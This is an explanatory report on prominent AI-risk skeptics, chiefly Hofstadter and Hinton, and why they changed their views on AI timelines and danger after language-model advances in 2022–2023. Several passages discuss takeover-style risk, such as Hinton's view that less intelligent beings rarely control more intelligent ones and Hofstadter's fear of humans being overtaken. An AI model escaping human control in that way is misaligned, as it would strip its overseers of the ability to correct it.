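# AI risk skeptics who changed their minds after language-model advances

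## What the skeptics doubted, and how a change of mind can be checked

In the spring of 2023, several well-known scientists who had long thought human-level AI (a system that can do about everything a human mind can) was remote said publicly that they had been wrong. At the end of March, Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the University of Montreal, signed an open letter calling on AI laboratories to stop training their most powerful systems for at least six months. At the start of May, Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies today's chatbots, announced that he was leaving Google to talk more freely about the dangers, as Smithsonian Magazine reported in *The ‘Godfather of A.I.’ Now Warns of Its Dangers*. By the end of June, Douglas Hofstadter, the cognitive scientist and author of *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, had told the podcast host Amy Jo Kim in the interview *Doug Hofstadter*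 that he found the speed of progress terrifying and thought about it every day.

Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, did not change his mind. He had shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's best-known prize, with Hinton and Bengio. He saw the same chatbots they did but complained of a "destructive moral panic", the New Statesman reported that June in a profile of Hinton.

### Two different doubts

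"Skeptic" can mean two things in this debate, and people often confuse them. Timeline skepticism is the view that human-level AI is many decades or centuries away. Danger skepticism is the view that advanced AI, whenever it comes, is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Suppose a researcher who expected human-level AI around 2100 watches a chatbot write a passable essay and moves her date to 2035. She is no longer a timeline skeptic, but she is still as much a danger skeptic as before, because she thinks whoever builds such a machine will manage to make it harmless.

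LeCun makes the same argument about harm as the invented researcher. He thinks engineers can restrain a very intelligent system by writing its objective function, the formula for what the system is to achieve, so that it deters bad behaviour. According to the New Statesman, he has no doubt that superhuman AI will exist one day, though in April 2023 he wrote that the field was still missing something big. If somebody found the missing piece next year, he would have to revise his estimate of when superhuman AI will arrive, but he could keep his view of the danger without contradicting himself.

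Hinton held the opposite combination for years, doubting that advanced AI would come soon but never much doubting that it could be dangerous. In 2015 he suggested that AI would not match the brain until at least 2070. That same year he told the *New Yorker* that less intelligent things have a poor record of controlling more intelligent ones. When an interviewer for the *New Statesman* asked why the prospect had not alarmed him back then, he answered that people care far more about what will happen in their children's lifetime.

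Bengio's earlier position was different again. In a 2017 TED talk, he told his audience to set their fears aside because machines were still very far from mastering the world as well as a two-year-old does. In that passage, at least, his only reason for reassurance was that such machines were a long way off, so a result showing that they would arrive sooner would remove it.

The distinction matters because a program that writes essays and computer code is fairly direct evidence about how much of a mind's work machines can do, but much weaker evidence about whether people could control a far more capable program.

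### What a large language model is

PaLM, ChatGPT and GPT-4 come up most often in the accounts from 2023. All three are large language models, which are neural networks that engineers train on large amounts of text to predict the next word or part of a word. A neural network is a very long calculation with billions of adjustable numbers, which researchers call weights or connections.

Training begins with the weights set more or less at random. A program takes a stretch of real text, say "the capital of France is", and hides what follows. The network computes a probability for every word in its vocabulary. The program then scores the prediction as −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gave to the true next word. A probability of 0.1 for "Paris" gives an error of about 2.3, and a probability of 0.9 gives an error of about 0.1. Backpropagation, the method that computes how each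 connection should change to reduce the error, yields a small correction for every weight. The program applies these corrections and moves on to the next piece of text, repeating the process over billions of words or more. The weights come to reflect whatever regularities help with the prediction, without anyone typing in rules of grammar or a list of capitals.

The program writes by picking a word using the predicted probabilities, adding it to the text, and repeating the calculation for the next word.

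None of this was new in 2022. Hinton had co-written the 1986 *Nature* paper that made backpropagation famous. The main change was in the quantity of text and computing power. Roger Grosse, a colleague of Hinton's at the University of Toronto, told the New Statesman that the systems had improved in "extremely regular ways" as developers added more of both. This was uncomfortable for timeline skeptics, many of whom had assumed that human-level AI would need several scientific discoveries that nobody had made yet, because the systems had become much more capable with no obvious discovery behind the gain.

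Google described PaLM, which had 540 billion weights, in April 2022. Google's published examples included explanations of why a joke is funny and worked answers to arithmetic word problems. The public could not use PaLM. People who worked at Google, as Hinton did, could see more of such a system than anyone outside.

When OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, what was new was mainly who could use it and how. OpenAI had taken an existing model, trained it further on human examples and ratings so that it would answer in conversation, and put it on a free website. It had 100 million users within two months. Researchers who had read about language models for years, but had perhaps not used one much, could now ask it their own questions.

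GPT-4 followed in March 2023. It accepted images as well as text, and OpenAI reported high scores on exams written for people, including a simulated bar exam. The New Statesman attributed the improvement purely to scale. That may be right, but OpenAI did not publish the model's size, training data or training method, so outsiders could not confirm it.

These systems also made errors that a schoolchild could spot. Hofstadter told Kim about a "proof" by ChatGPT that every number of the form 3*n* + 1 is odd, although *n* = 1 gives 4. There were many such failures in 2023, so someone could stay a skeptic without ignoring the evidence.

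### The pause letter and the extinction statement

Two public documents from that spring roughly indicate who was worried. One is *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), the letter that Bengio signed. It was published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies. The letter's page is dated 22 March, but the letter seems to have reached the press a week later. In *Fortune* on 29 March, Kahn (2023) counted more than 1,100 signatories. Bengio signed the same day, according to *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*, from Mila, the Quebec research institute he founded. The count on the letter's page later passed 31,000.

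The signatories wanted all laboratories to immediately stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable, and would not apply to other AI research. If the laboratories did not agree quickly, governments were to impose a moratorium. During the pause, developers and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, checked by outside auditors and strict enough to make the systems safe beyond a reasonable doubt.

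The statement on extinction is a single sentence, dated 30 May in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). Its signatories wanted the world to treat "the risk of extinction from AI" as a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. They proposed no measure, gave no date and put no number on the risk. The organisers explain on the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* page that they kept it short to make it easier for people to voice concern about the most severe risks, and to show how many experts shared that concern.

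Hinton signed the statement but not the letter. According to Smithsonian Magazine, he told CNN that he saw no sense in the United States stopping while countries such as China continued. Bengio signed both. Grosse signed the statement, as did Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin who is also one of the narrower cases. The several hundred names that the Center displays first do not include Hofstadter, LeCun, or the computer scientists Donald Knuth and Melanie Mitchell. The full list is longer, so Hofstadter, Knuth and Mitchell may still have signed. LeCun did not sign, as DW reported in *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'*.

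LeCun did not sign the pause letter, although Smithsonian Magazine reported that he had. The online form let people enter names that were not their own, and LeCun's name was briefly on the list, as was Xi Jinping's.

Even a genuine signature is weak evidence of what someone believes about AI risk, and so is a missing one. Hinton didn't sign the letter because of a judgement about China, although he was worried about AI. Some people who did sign were still skeptical about timelines. The Future of Life Institute's *Six Month Pause Expiry Press Release with Signatories* (2023) lists among the letter's prominent signatories the psychologist Gary Marcus, who has argued for years that language models are a long way from human-level AI. He could sign without changing his mind because the letter's complaints include propaganda and lost jobs, neither of which requires a machine as capable as a person.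 The extinction statement is a better marker of concern about catastrophe, but somebody could sign it while believing the danger was eighty years off.

### The record that each case needs

In this report, a reversal is a public change from doubt to concern, with both views on record. To check one, a reader needs dated statements of the old and new views, the result the person names as the cause, and whatever the person has said since.

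A skeptic's old statement is the hardest evidence to find and the most useful. It shows what the person doubted, and how strongly, before they knew what was coming. Ideally it contains a year. Smithsonian Magazine reported that Hinton once thought machines might need up to 50 years to outsmart people and now tentatively said 5 to 20. The report doesn't say when the 50 years began, so readers can't calculate from it how far his estimate moved. But in 2015 he had said 2070 at the earliest, and 5 to 20 years from 2023 means 2028 to 2043, so his estimate came forward by at least 27 years. If a skeptic also said in advance which result would change their mind, the record should include that too, because it is the only basis for testing whether they meant it.

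An earlier statement is better evidence of what changed someone's mind if it was made shortly before the change. Bengio's talk dates from 2017, six years before he signed the letter, and his views could have shifted gradually over that time without any single result being responsible. In Mila's *Statement from Yoshua Bengio after signing open letter on giant AI systems*, he wrote that progress had accelerated unexpectedly and that he would probably not have signed such a letter a year earlier. That would put most of the change between the spring of 2022 and the spring of 2023, though the only evidence for that timing is his own account.

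A claim about what caused a change of mind can be checked against the order of events. Grosse told the New Statesman that Hinton emailed him in February 2023, worried about the rate of progress and a good chance that humanity would end within 20 years. OpenAI released GPT-4 the following month, so the release may have strengthened Hinton's fears but cannot have started them.

Later statements show whether the new view lasted. Chatbots were all over the news in spring 2023, and a scientist might have voiced concerns then that he dropped within months. In autumn 2025, Hinton and Bengio both signed a call to ban the development of superintelligent AI until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and strong public support for it, The Decoder reported. Their signatures are good evidence that their concern persisted, but poor evidence about their forecasts of when advanced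 AI will arrive, because they could have revised those in either direction and still signed.

Skeptics who changed their minds may misremember what they used to think. Psychologists have long known that once people learn how something turned out, they tend to remember having thought it more likely than they did. A converted skeptic with this hindsight bias would understate how far he had moved. He might also overstate it, because a sudden awakening makes a better story than a slow drift, and interviewers prefer it. Because these errors run in opposite directions, a reader cannot correct for them with a fixed rule. Hinton described the problem when explaining ChatGPT's mistakes to the New Statesman. He said that when people are asked about something long ago, they produce a plausible story that fits the traces of memory they still have, and they believe it.

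Hinton described his change of mind in two different ways in May 2023. Early that month, Hamilton (2023), in *The 'godfather of AI' says he's scared tech will get smarter*, quoted him as having "suddenly switched" his views on whether machines would become more intelligent than people. On 30 May he told the New Statesman that he had always expected AI to catch up with the brain, and that only the speed had surprised him. It is therefore unclear whether he had doubted that this would happen or had just expected it to happen later. His remark from 2015 suggests he had just expected it later, unless he had grown more doubtful in the years between.

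Colleagues' memories are no more reliable. After Hinton spoke at Cambridge that spring, LeCun tweeted that Hinton had only started thinking about these things a couple of months before, and that until then he had not believed machines were anywhere close to human level. The second claim fits the record, but the first does not, because Hinton's remark about less intelligent things controlling more intelligent ones had appeared in a magazine eight years earlier.

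## Douglas Hofstadter: from a goal centuries away to fear of being overtaken

Hofstadter always thought intelligent machines were possible in principle, because he saw the mind as what a physical brain does. He only doubted that anyone would build one soon. He told Kim that when he started out, he felt it would be hundreds of years before a machine came anywhere near the human mind, and even then he pictured it approaching from below without reaching the human level. The goal seemed so distant that he didn't worry about it.

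That is a recollection from 2023 and may be unreliable, but Hofstadter also made written predictions. Near the end of *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), he listed ten questions about the future of artificial intelligence and guessed at the answers. Two of the guesses, about chess and music, were specific enough to check against later programs.

### Chess

Hofstadter guessed in the book that no chess program would ever be able to beat everybody. He thought the machines that could do it would instead be "programs of general intelligence" (quoted in Davis, *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*), as temperamental as people. One of them might turn down a game, saying it was bored with chess and would rather talk about poetry.

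Melanie Mitchell, who wrote her doctoral thesis under Hofstadter, explains in her 2019 book *Artificial Intelligence: A Guide for Thinking Humans* why he thought so. In the mid-1970s the best chess programs played like good amateurs by looking ahead through huge numbers of possible moves. Hofstadter's friend Eliot Hearst, a psychologist and chess champion, had written a great deal about how differently human experts play. They recognise the type of position at a glance, and each type calls for a certain kind of strategy. Hearst argued that programs would never match the best humans without this ability to see patterns and handle abstract concepts, and Hofstadter found that convincing.

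In 1997 IBM's chess machine Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, over six games. It still played by looking ahead, only much faster than its predecessors. Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, had already given up on Hofstadter's 1979 guess after an earlier match, which Kasparov won. He wrote that a program already existed that could beat almost anyone but could not explain what checkmate is. He still thought Hofstadter was right about something deeper. Kasparov had won the earlier match by stepping back from the game, finding the machine's weaknesses and exploiting them, and this ability to move between levels is the central theme of Hofstadter's book. Kasparov's loss in 1997 spoiled the example, but Davis had said in advance that the point would survive a defeat.

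Hofstadter gave his own conclusion in Hofstadter (2001), a long essay on computer music. He compared chess to calculating the digits of π, at which computers had long ago outdone people without hurting anyone's dignity. Deep Blue, he wrote, "taught us that chess is more mechanical than we had realized". He still believed that human intelligence is profound and mysterious, and said he did not expect full human intelligence ever to come out of something with a far simpler architecture than a brain.

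Hofstadter had said that chess required general intelligence, and then a machine with none succeeded at it. One reasonable inference is that chess needs less than he thought, and this is the only one in the essay. Another possibility is that he was not very good at judging which tasks need general intelligence, in which case his opinions about translation or essay writing also deserved less trust. By 2014 he was closer to this second view. Mitchell reports that he called himself "dead wrong" about chess that year, and that the rise of chess programs had first made him doubt his view of what AI could do in the near future.

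### Music

The guess about music mattered far more to him. He told Mitchell that it was one of the most important parts of the book and that he would have staked his life on it. He had written in 1979 that computer programs would not produce new kinds of beauty for a long time. Some people imagined that a cheap, mass-produced box would soon turn out pieces Chopin or Bach might have written had they lived longer. Hofstadter called this "a grotesque and shameful misestimation of the depth of the human spirit". He thought a program that composed like Chopin or Bach would have to make its own way through the world and feel what happened to it.

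In *Sounds Like Bach*, an essay written about a quarter of a century later, Hofstadter recalls that in the spring of 1995 he came across a book by David Cope, a music professor at the University of California at Santa Cruz. It included a mazurka in the style of Chopin by Cope's program EMI (Experiments in Musical Intelligence). Hofstadter had revered Chopin all his life and felt sure that nobody could fool him. He played the piece several times at his piano. It had a few glitches, but it was new, it sounded like Chopin, and it seemed to express something. He was "truly shaken", because the program had never heard a note or had an emotion.

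Cope fed EMI a composer's pieces, and the program chopped them into fragments and reassembled them in a new order. Two rules kept the result coherent. Each voice had to move from note to note much as the voices in the originals did, and each fragment had to go in a place like the one it came from. Hofstadter compares this to a jigsaw puzzle, in which each piece must fit its neighbours by shape and also make sense in the picture. Hofstadter says he would have paid the method little or no attention if he had only read about it, but listening to the music changed his mind.

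He began to lecture about EMI and to test his audiences. When he played them short pieces, some by Bach and some by EMI imitating Bach, about two thirds of the listeners usually recognised the real Bach. At the Eastman School of Music in Rochester, New York, he played one mazurka by Chopin and one by EMI. By his account, nearly all of the composition and music-theory faculty mistook EMI's piece for the real Chopin. A student who had made the same mistake wrote to him about the "collective gasp" when he announced the answer.

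The vote covered only one pair of pieces, so it shows that EMI could fool those professors at least once, but not how often it would have. Even that was more than Hofstadter would have believed in 1979. One good defence of his old position remained. EMI had no life experience of its own, but it built its mazurka from fragments of Chopin's work, so any feeling the Eastman faculty heard may have been Chopin's. People now make the same argument about language models and the human writing they learn from.

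Hofstadter took little comfort in that. He feared that a mechanism thousands or millions of times simpler than a human being could produce music, which he had always taken as a message from one soul to another. The idea of a machine composing did not in itself threaten him, because he had long believed that people are machines of a kind. In gloomy moods, he listed what it might mean if such a simple mechanism could compose: that Chopin, music itself, or the human mind was shallower than he had thought.

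### The 2014 meeting at Google

In May 2014 Hofstadter spoke to about 20 Google engineers who worked on AI. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, who was helping to lead the company's work on machine intelligence, arranged the visit. Mitchell went along, and she opens her book with the scene. The remarks she quotes come from an interview she did with Hofstadter afterwards, but she says they match the content and tone of what he told the group.

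Hofstadter told the engineers that he was terrified. When he started working on AI in the 1970s, he said, it had been an intellectual adventure with no apparent danger. Until recently he had thought that human-level AI had no chance of arriving in his lifetime or even his children's. He described his mistake about chess and then his experience with EMI, which he called the "quintessential example" of his fears about AI. Google had also embraced Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and author who predicts a "Singularity", a point at which AI that improves itself rapidly passes human intelligence. Hofstadter strongly doubted this, but it still disturbed him. He said that Kurzweil's followers might have the timescale wrong, but that they might also be right, in which case people would think nothing was happening until computers were suddenly smarter than them and "we will be relics".

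The engineers looked mystified. Several of them expected human-level AI within about 30 years and saw nothing in that to be afraid of.

Mitchell concluded that Hofstadter feared intelligence, creativity and perhaps consciousness would turn out to be too easy to produce, a "bag of tricks" that a brute-force program could copy. She didn't think he was worried about AI becoming too clever, too malicious or too invasive. Her reading fits what he had written about EMI very well, but it doesn't cover his remark about relics or his statement in the same talk that he did not want his children to be left in the dust. Those remarks are about being overtaken, which would be a loss even if the machines turned out to be as deep and complicated as Chopin. Like the fear Mitchell described, this one doesn't involve machines attacking anybody.

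The fear of being overtaken depends on when it might happen, and in 2014 Hofstadter still doubted Kurzweil's dates, though he no longer trusted that doubt. He had been uneasy for some time, and partly in public. The philosopher David Chalmers noted in a 2010 paper that Hofstadter had organised symposia on superintelligent machines at Indiana University in 1999 and at Stanford in 2000. People who knew about those symposia or had read his essays on EMI could have seen his unease. Far more people probably knew him from his articles for general magazines, where he mostly explained what the latest programs could not do.

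### Nine trick questions for GPT-3

In June 2022, *The Economist* published Hofstadter's *Artificial neural networks today are not conscious, according to Douglas Hofstadter*, the last of these articles before ChatGPT's release. He wrote about GPT-3, the OpenAI language model that came before the one behind ChatGPT. He and a colleague, David Bender, had amused themselves by asking it nonsensical questions. Its answers included that fried eggs typically eat toast and fruit for breakfast, that Egypt was transported across the Golden Gate Bridge for the second time on 13 October 2017, and that a violin will break into four parts if you drop a jelly bean on it.

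Hofstadter called these answers "cluelessly clueless", meaning that GPT-3 had no idea that it had no idea. He thought it had absorbed an enormous amount of text but had no concepts behind its prose. In his view, it answered well when a question resembled something in that text and babbled when nothing did. Most people asked it easy questions, so they came away believing it could think.

He also forecast that "such a stage" was at least decades away, perhaps more. By this he meant consciousness, which in his view requires a system to know its own habits, strengths and weaknesses as well as a person knows theirs. He did not say when machines would match people at intellectual work, and he allowed that networks that could see, hear and act as well as use language might eventually form flexible concepts and recognise an absurd question. He asked readers not to hold him to the forecast, because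 the world was changing faster than he had ever expected. What he said a year later does differ from this essay, but by less than the two headlines suggest.

Critics soon argued that he had tested GPT-3 unfairly. *contra hofstadter on gpt 3 nonsense*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that GPT-3 caught much of the nonsense when it was told before the questions to answer "yo be real" to any that were nonsense. Without that instruction, GPT-3 may have given silly answers because it continues a text in whatever way seems most probable, and after a quiz question that is a confident answer. Each answer then becomes part of the text, so one silly reply makes the next more likely.

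Other people tried the same instruction and got mixed results. One found that GPT-3 also answered "yo be real" when asked who President Warren Harding's great-grandparents were, a sensible question with an obscure answer. That suggested it could not distinguish nonsense from facts it hadn't learned. Another reran the list with a setting that generates 20 candidate answers and keeps the most probable. GPT-3 then did better on most of the unanswerable questions, often answering that there was no record of the thing, but it also answered that asking whether ten elephants fit in a Tesla was nonsense.

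Another commenter defended Hofstadter with an argument about probability. Nonsense questions are rare in ordinary text, so before reading a question GPT-3 should assign perhaps a 1 in 10,000 chance that it is nonsense. The "yo be real" instruction indicates that some questions will be nonsense, which might raise the chance to 1 in 3. Both figures are guesses, but they show how much the instruction helps. Suppose the model should object only when the probability of nonsense reaches 80%. Starting from 1 in 3, it needs a likelihood ratio of 8, meaning that the wording must be 8 times as probable in a nonsense question as in a sensible one. Starting from 1 in 10,000, it needs a ratio of about 40,000. A superficial clue might provide a factor of 8, for example that "Obama" and "prime number" seldom occur in the same sentence. To get a factor of 40,000, a model probably has to use some information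 about how big Egypt is and what a bridge can carry.

On this argument, the critics showed that GPT-3 had some ability to tell sense from nonsense, and Hofstadter showed that the ability was too weak to work without a hint. Nine questions were too few to support his claim that there were no concepts at all behind the answers.

The weakness did not last long. ChatGPT came out less than six months after the essay, and commenters on the same post reported that it handled Hofstadter's examples without any special instruction, though one added that such models still often made things up. These commenters were individual users who did not run a controlled test. The nine questions are no longer a good test for models released since then, including those of 2026, because they have been on the web for years along with long discussions of the right response. A model may have learned the answers in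 training, so repeating Hofstadter's experiment now would require new nonsense questions.

### What he said in the summer of 2023

When Hofstadter spoke to Kim a year after the *Economist* essay, he described a series of results that had changed his mind. Certain systems had given him pause perhaps 20 years earlier, and computers had since begun doing things they "shouldn't be able to do" at an accelerating pace. He mentioned Deep Blue, the programs that beat the best Go players, machine translation, sensible answers to difficult questions, and poetry. He said that his system of beliefs was collapsing and that he found it traumatic.

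This list doesn't match the older record very well. He put Deep Blue first, although in 2001 he had written that a computer's success at chess did not make him feel particularly threatened. He left out EMI, which had shaken him more than anything else and which he had called the best example of his fears. He may have picked events an audience would recognise, or he may have looked back from 2023 and seen Deep Blue as the start of a trend not yet visible in 1997. Either way, the list is better evidence of how the change looked to him in 2023 than of what he felt as each event happened.

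He also explained why he no longer thought a chatbot's words were empty, using a rule he had worked out long before. In the mid-1960s he wrote a program that produced grammatical sentences by choosing words at random. Some were funny, and he wondered why they meant nothing when his own sentences meant something. He concluded that symbols have meaning when they track things in the world consistently and over a long time, which the words in his program did not do. He told Kim that much of what ChatGPT produced seemed to meet this standard, though it still wrote nonsense now and then. He then reasoned that if the symbols have meaning, there are ideas; if there are ideas, there is thinking; and if there is thinking, there is some degree of consciousness. He called this a slippery slope and said nobody knew how far down it we were.

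A critic could reject the first step, because most of what a language model learns about a violin is how people write about violins. Whether that counts as keeping track of violins is in dispute, and Hofstadter's rule does not settle it. A critic could also dispute the last step, which depends on Hofstadter's further belief that all thinking brings some consciousness with it.

The *New York Times* columnist David Brooks heard the interview, was startled by it and telephoned him. In Brooks's column of 13 July, Hofstadter says that ChatGPT was "jumping through hoops I would never have imagined it could". He was also more exact about what had changed his mind. He has long held that intelligence is the ability to find the essence of a complicated situation, which people mostly do by analogy. Brooks gives the example of someone telling him they didn't read his column, and him replying that he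 never wanted them to. They will think of sour grapes, ignoring nearly everything about the situation except the part that matters. Hofstadter told Brooks that AI could not do this reliably two years earlier, but was now doing it all the time.

This reason ought to carry the most weight of those Hofstadter gave that summer, because he spent his career studying analogy. He had concluded from chess and Go only that those games don't require a mind. If programs could find the essence of a situation, they were doing what he thought a mind does. Unfortunately, the column describes no test. Hofstadter had published the trick questions that GPT-3 failed, so that others could check them, but the column doesn't list analogies that GPT-3's successors got right.

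Brooks was shaken but only half persuaded. He thought the programs were piggybacking on human thought, because people build up wisdom through experience and put some of it into words, and the machine then plays with the words. One could have made much the same defence against EMI. Brooks reports that Hofstadter responded by asking how anyone could deny that a system understands when it keeps performing these tasks in ways that make sense.

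When Kim's interview turned to dates, Hofstadter said he had no way of knowing what he meant by "soon". He said part of him thought 5 years, part of him thought 20, and part of him had no idea. The numbers match the range Hinton gave that spring, but Hofstadter gave no probabilities or method, so he was describing a state of mind more than making a forecast. Still, he was now thinking in years rather than centuries, and was no longer a timeline skeptic.

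He was much less definite about extinction, saying it was not clear whether the machines would destroy humanity, though it was "certainly conceivable". He gave no probability for that either. The Decoder's *Douglas Hofstadter thinks GPT-4 may undermine the "nature of truth"* (2023) put him on the side of the "AI doomers", which is fair to his mood but overstates what he predicted. Most of what he told Kim was about a different outcome, in which people survive but no longer matter much, and the machines become as incomprehensible to us as we are to cockroaches. He almost felt that humans would deserve it, because they forget things, confuse things and contradict themselves all the time. He also said that a handover to humanity's successors might be all right if it took hundreds of years, but he was terrified because it seemed to be happening within a few.

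He had described the same fear at Google nine years earlier, but then he thought it would come true only for later generations. If being overtaken counts as a danger, he doesn't seem to have been much of a skeptic about AI's dangers in 2014.

### Can a network that runs in one direction think?

Hofstadter told Kim that language models are "feed-forward", meaning that their artificial neurons fire in only one direction, from input to output. He said he would never have thought that deep thinking could come out of such a network. It made no sense to him, and he took that as a sign of his own naivety.

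This mattered to Hofstadter because he believes that the self, or "I", arises from what he calls a strange loop, in which a system represents itself and responds to its own activity. A network with no path from output back to input seems very unlikely to contain one. It also seems to be what he had ruled out in 2001, an intelligence with a much simpler architecture than the brain's. So when such a network seemed to think, he began to suspect that the human mind was less mysterious and complex than he had supposed when he wrote his books.

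His description is right for the choice of a single word, which the model makes by passing the text through its layers once, in one direction. But the model adds each word to the text before computing the next one, so the whole process does contain a loop. A model that writes out its intermediate steps can therefore use earlier steps to work out later ones.

How much information this loop can carry is debatable. If a model chooses from a vocabulary of 50,000 words and parts of words, each choice conveys about 16 bits (log₂ 50,000 ≈ 15.6), which is tiny compared with what goes on inside the network. But the model normally also keeps the intermediate results from all the earlier words, which can run to gigabytes, and uses them when choosing each new word. It never revises those results, and only the chosen word passes from the top of the network back to the bottom. In a brain, signals run backwards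 between regions all the time, whether or not the person is speaking.

So Hofstadter had less reason to be puzzled than he thought. If deep thinking needs a loop, language models have one, though it is narrow and falls far short of the detailed self-knowledge he asked for in *The Economist*. That weakens his argument that the mind must be simpler than he had believed. It doesn't affect his argument about dates, which depended on what the programs could do rather than how they were built.

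### Did he read a mind into fluent text?

An obvious objection to Hofstadter's change of mind is that he fell for the Eliza effect, the tendency to read understanding into a computer's words, which he had warned about long before ChatGPT. The effect is named after ELIZA, the first chatbot, which Joseph Weizenbaum of MIT wrote in the 1960s. Although the program was primitive, some of its users thought they were talking to something intelligent.

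There is some evidence that the Eliza effect influenced Hofstadter. By his own account, EMI's music impressed him but its method did not, which is how someone would react if they judged a program by the surface of its output. He also told Kim that with GPT-4 "it feels like there is something more there", which is the kind of feeling the Eliza effect produces.

But Hofstadter was not easily fooled. A year earlier, he had looked for GPT-3's weak points, found them, and told readers that people were fooled because they asked it easy questions. By the time he became more impressed, the programs had improved at the kind of question he used. The objection also applies to only part of what he said. Someone who wrongly sees a mind in a chatbot is wrong about whether it is conscious, but could still be right that machines will soon outdo people at most intellectual work. A machine can outperform people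 without seeming conscious, as when Deep Blue beat Kasparov at chess.

Hofstadter was still criticising language models in July 2023, which makes his position harder to characterise. Between the release of the interview and Brooks's column, he published an essay in *The Atlantic*, which The Decoder summarises. Someone had asked GPT-4 to explain, in Hofstadter's voice, why he wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, and he judged the result "a travesty from top to bottom". He was baffled that so many intelligent people, some of them his friends, wanted to let such systems do their intellectual work. He described a chatbot as "chatting randomly away at dazzling speed" and warned that treating programs with no experience outside text as reliable authorities would undermine the nature of truth.

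Parts of this are easy to reconcile with the interview. He had told Kim that the programs still made too many mistakes to count as more intelligent than people, but a system can be unreliable now and improving fast. He could fear both that they would soon be too good and that people already trusted them too much. The word "randomly" is harder to reconcile, because in the interview he had contrasted ChatGPT with his program from the 1960s on the grounds that the older program pushed words around at random and ChatGPT did not. It seems likely that he had not settled the question, and that he leaned one way when he thought about the general trend and the other way when he was reading a bad piece of prose.

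By 2025 he was leaning further towards doubt, at least about consciousness. In *Are LLMs starting to become sentient?*, Marcus published a letter from Hofstadter to a reader who believed a chatbot had shown signs of consciousness. Hofstadter wrote that he had received dozens of such emails in the past year or two. Mind Matters' *Computer scientist responds to claims that chatbots are conscious* quotes him as saying that texts of this kind strike him as "empty and flat", and emptier the more of them he reads. He reminds his correspondent that the models have absorbed thousands of science-fiction stories about conscious robots, and warns him about the Eliza effect. He now writes that being an "I" means having experiences in the physical world, with suffering, joy, curiosity and a fear of death.

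That was the third standard for consciousness he had used in about three years. In 2022 he held that a conscious system had to know itself as well as a person does. In 2023 he was prepared to grant some consciousness to anything whose symbols tracked the world well enough to count as thinking. In 2025 he held that a conscious system had to live a life. These standards may be compatible, because a little consciousness is less than a full self, but a chatbot is much more likely to meet the second than the others. He moved a long way toward accepting machine consciousness in 2023 and then at least part of the way back.

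Hofstadter gave his range of 5 to 20 years for machines overtaking people in the interview with Kim. He neither repeats nor withdraws it in the letter, and the quoted passages do not discuss timing. Someone who finds chatbots empty could still expect machines to overtake people within 20 years.

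## Geoffrey Hinton: why he stopped believing the brain was the better learner

Hinton had spent his career on the kind of network that unsettled Hofstadter, and he already believed that such networks could learn. In 2023 he changed his mind about how well they learn compared with a brain. He had long assumed that the brain had the better learning method and that engineers would have to copy more of it before machines could match people. Within a few months he decided that the machines probably had the better method already.

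### What he expected before 2023

When the journalist Robert Wright interviewed Hinton in 1983, most AI researchers wanted machines to reason by manipulating symbols, as a mathematician does. Hinton wanted to build networks of simple units loosely modelled on neurons, as Wright (2026) recalls in *I interviewed the 'Godfather of AI' in 1983*. He thought the project might take a century to succeed, according to Rothman (2023) in *Why the Godfather of A.I. Fears What He's Built*. The work didn't frighten him. When he saw *The Terminator* in the 1980s, he was pleased that it made neural networks look promising, even though the network in the film destroys the world.

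Khatchadourian (2015), in *The Doomsday Invention*, reports a conversation between Hinton and Nick Bostrom after a 2015 meeting of AI researchers at the Royal Society in London. Bostrom is the Oxford philosopher whose book *Superintelligence* had warned that advanced AI might drive humanity extinct. Hinton said he expected AI "no sooner than 2070". In Bostrom's recent poll of AI researchers, the median answer gave even odds of human-level AI by 2050, 20 years before Hinton's earliest date.

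Hinton added that he was in "the camp that is hopeless". He was probably referring to a remark Bostrom had made earlier in the day. Bostrom had complained that two camps saw no reason to work on controlling advanced AI now, one because it thought the problem was hopeless and the other because it thought the problem would solve itself. When Bostrom asked what he meant, Hinton said that political systems would use AI to terrorise people. Bostrom then asked why he was doing the research. Hinton said he could give the usual arguments, but the truth was that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet".

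Khatchadourian asked Hinton whether anyone could control an AI. Hinton compared this to a child controlling its parents. A baby can do it, he said, because biology has wired the mother to respond, but in general less intelligent things do not have a good record of controlling more intelligent ones. Many prominent AI researchers at the time dismissed Bostrom's fears as implausible or a distraction. Hinton did not doubt the danger, though he firmly doubted that such AI would arrive soon.

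Two years later, he suggested why he expected a long wait. Slashdot's *Artificial Intelligence Pioneer Says We Need To Start Over* (2017) reproduces part of an interview he gave to Axios at a conference in Toronto that September. He said he was "deeply suspicious" of backpropagation, the training method he had helped make famous, and that his view was "throw it all away and start again". He thought researchers would probably have to invent entirely new methods to make much more progress. Other scientists at the conference said backpropagation still had a central role.

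If human-level AI needs a discovery that nobody has made, it could easily be 50 years away. Hinton's remark also implied a prediction that has not held up well. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, was new that year, so researchers did need some invention. But developers still train transformers by backpropagation.

### The rule he had followed for 50 years

On an October 2023 panel organised by the Center for Brains, Minds and Machines at MIT, Hinton said that for 50 years he had thought AI would work a bit better if you made it a bit more like the brain. He said he no longer really believed this, and called it "a radically new thought" for him (transcript in CBMM, 2023).

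The old rule had worked well for Hinton. The idea of a network that learns by changing the strengths of its connections came from the brain, and he told the panel about some smaller ideas that did too. One was dropout, in which the training program switches off some of the network's units at random at each step so that the network can't depend too heavily on any of them. It came from thinking about neurons that fail to fire when they should. Another was a simpler way to calculate a unit's output. Researchers used to pass the unit's total input through a smooth S-shaped curve. With the newer method, the output is zero if the total is negative and otherwise equals the total. Two colleagues had told Hinton that this was a better model of a real neuron, and it also worked better in practice. He could reasonably expect the next useful idea to come from the brain as well.

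Backpropagation did not fit the pattern, because many neuroscientists doubt that the brain uses it. It requires error signals to travel backwards through the network along connections that match the forward ones, and nobody has found wiring in the brain that clearly does this. If the brain learns in some other way, and learns better, then a better method exists. That would explain Hinton's suspicion in 2017. The argument assumes that the brain learns better, and Hinton gave up that assumption in 2023.

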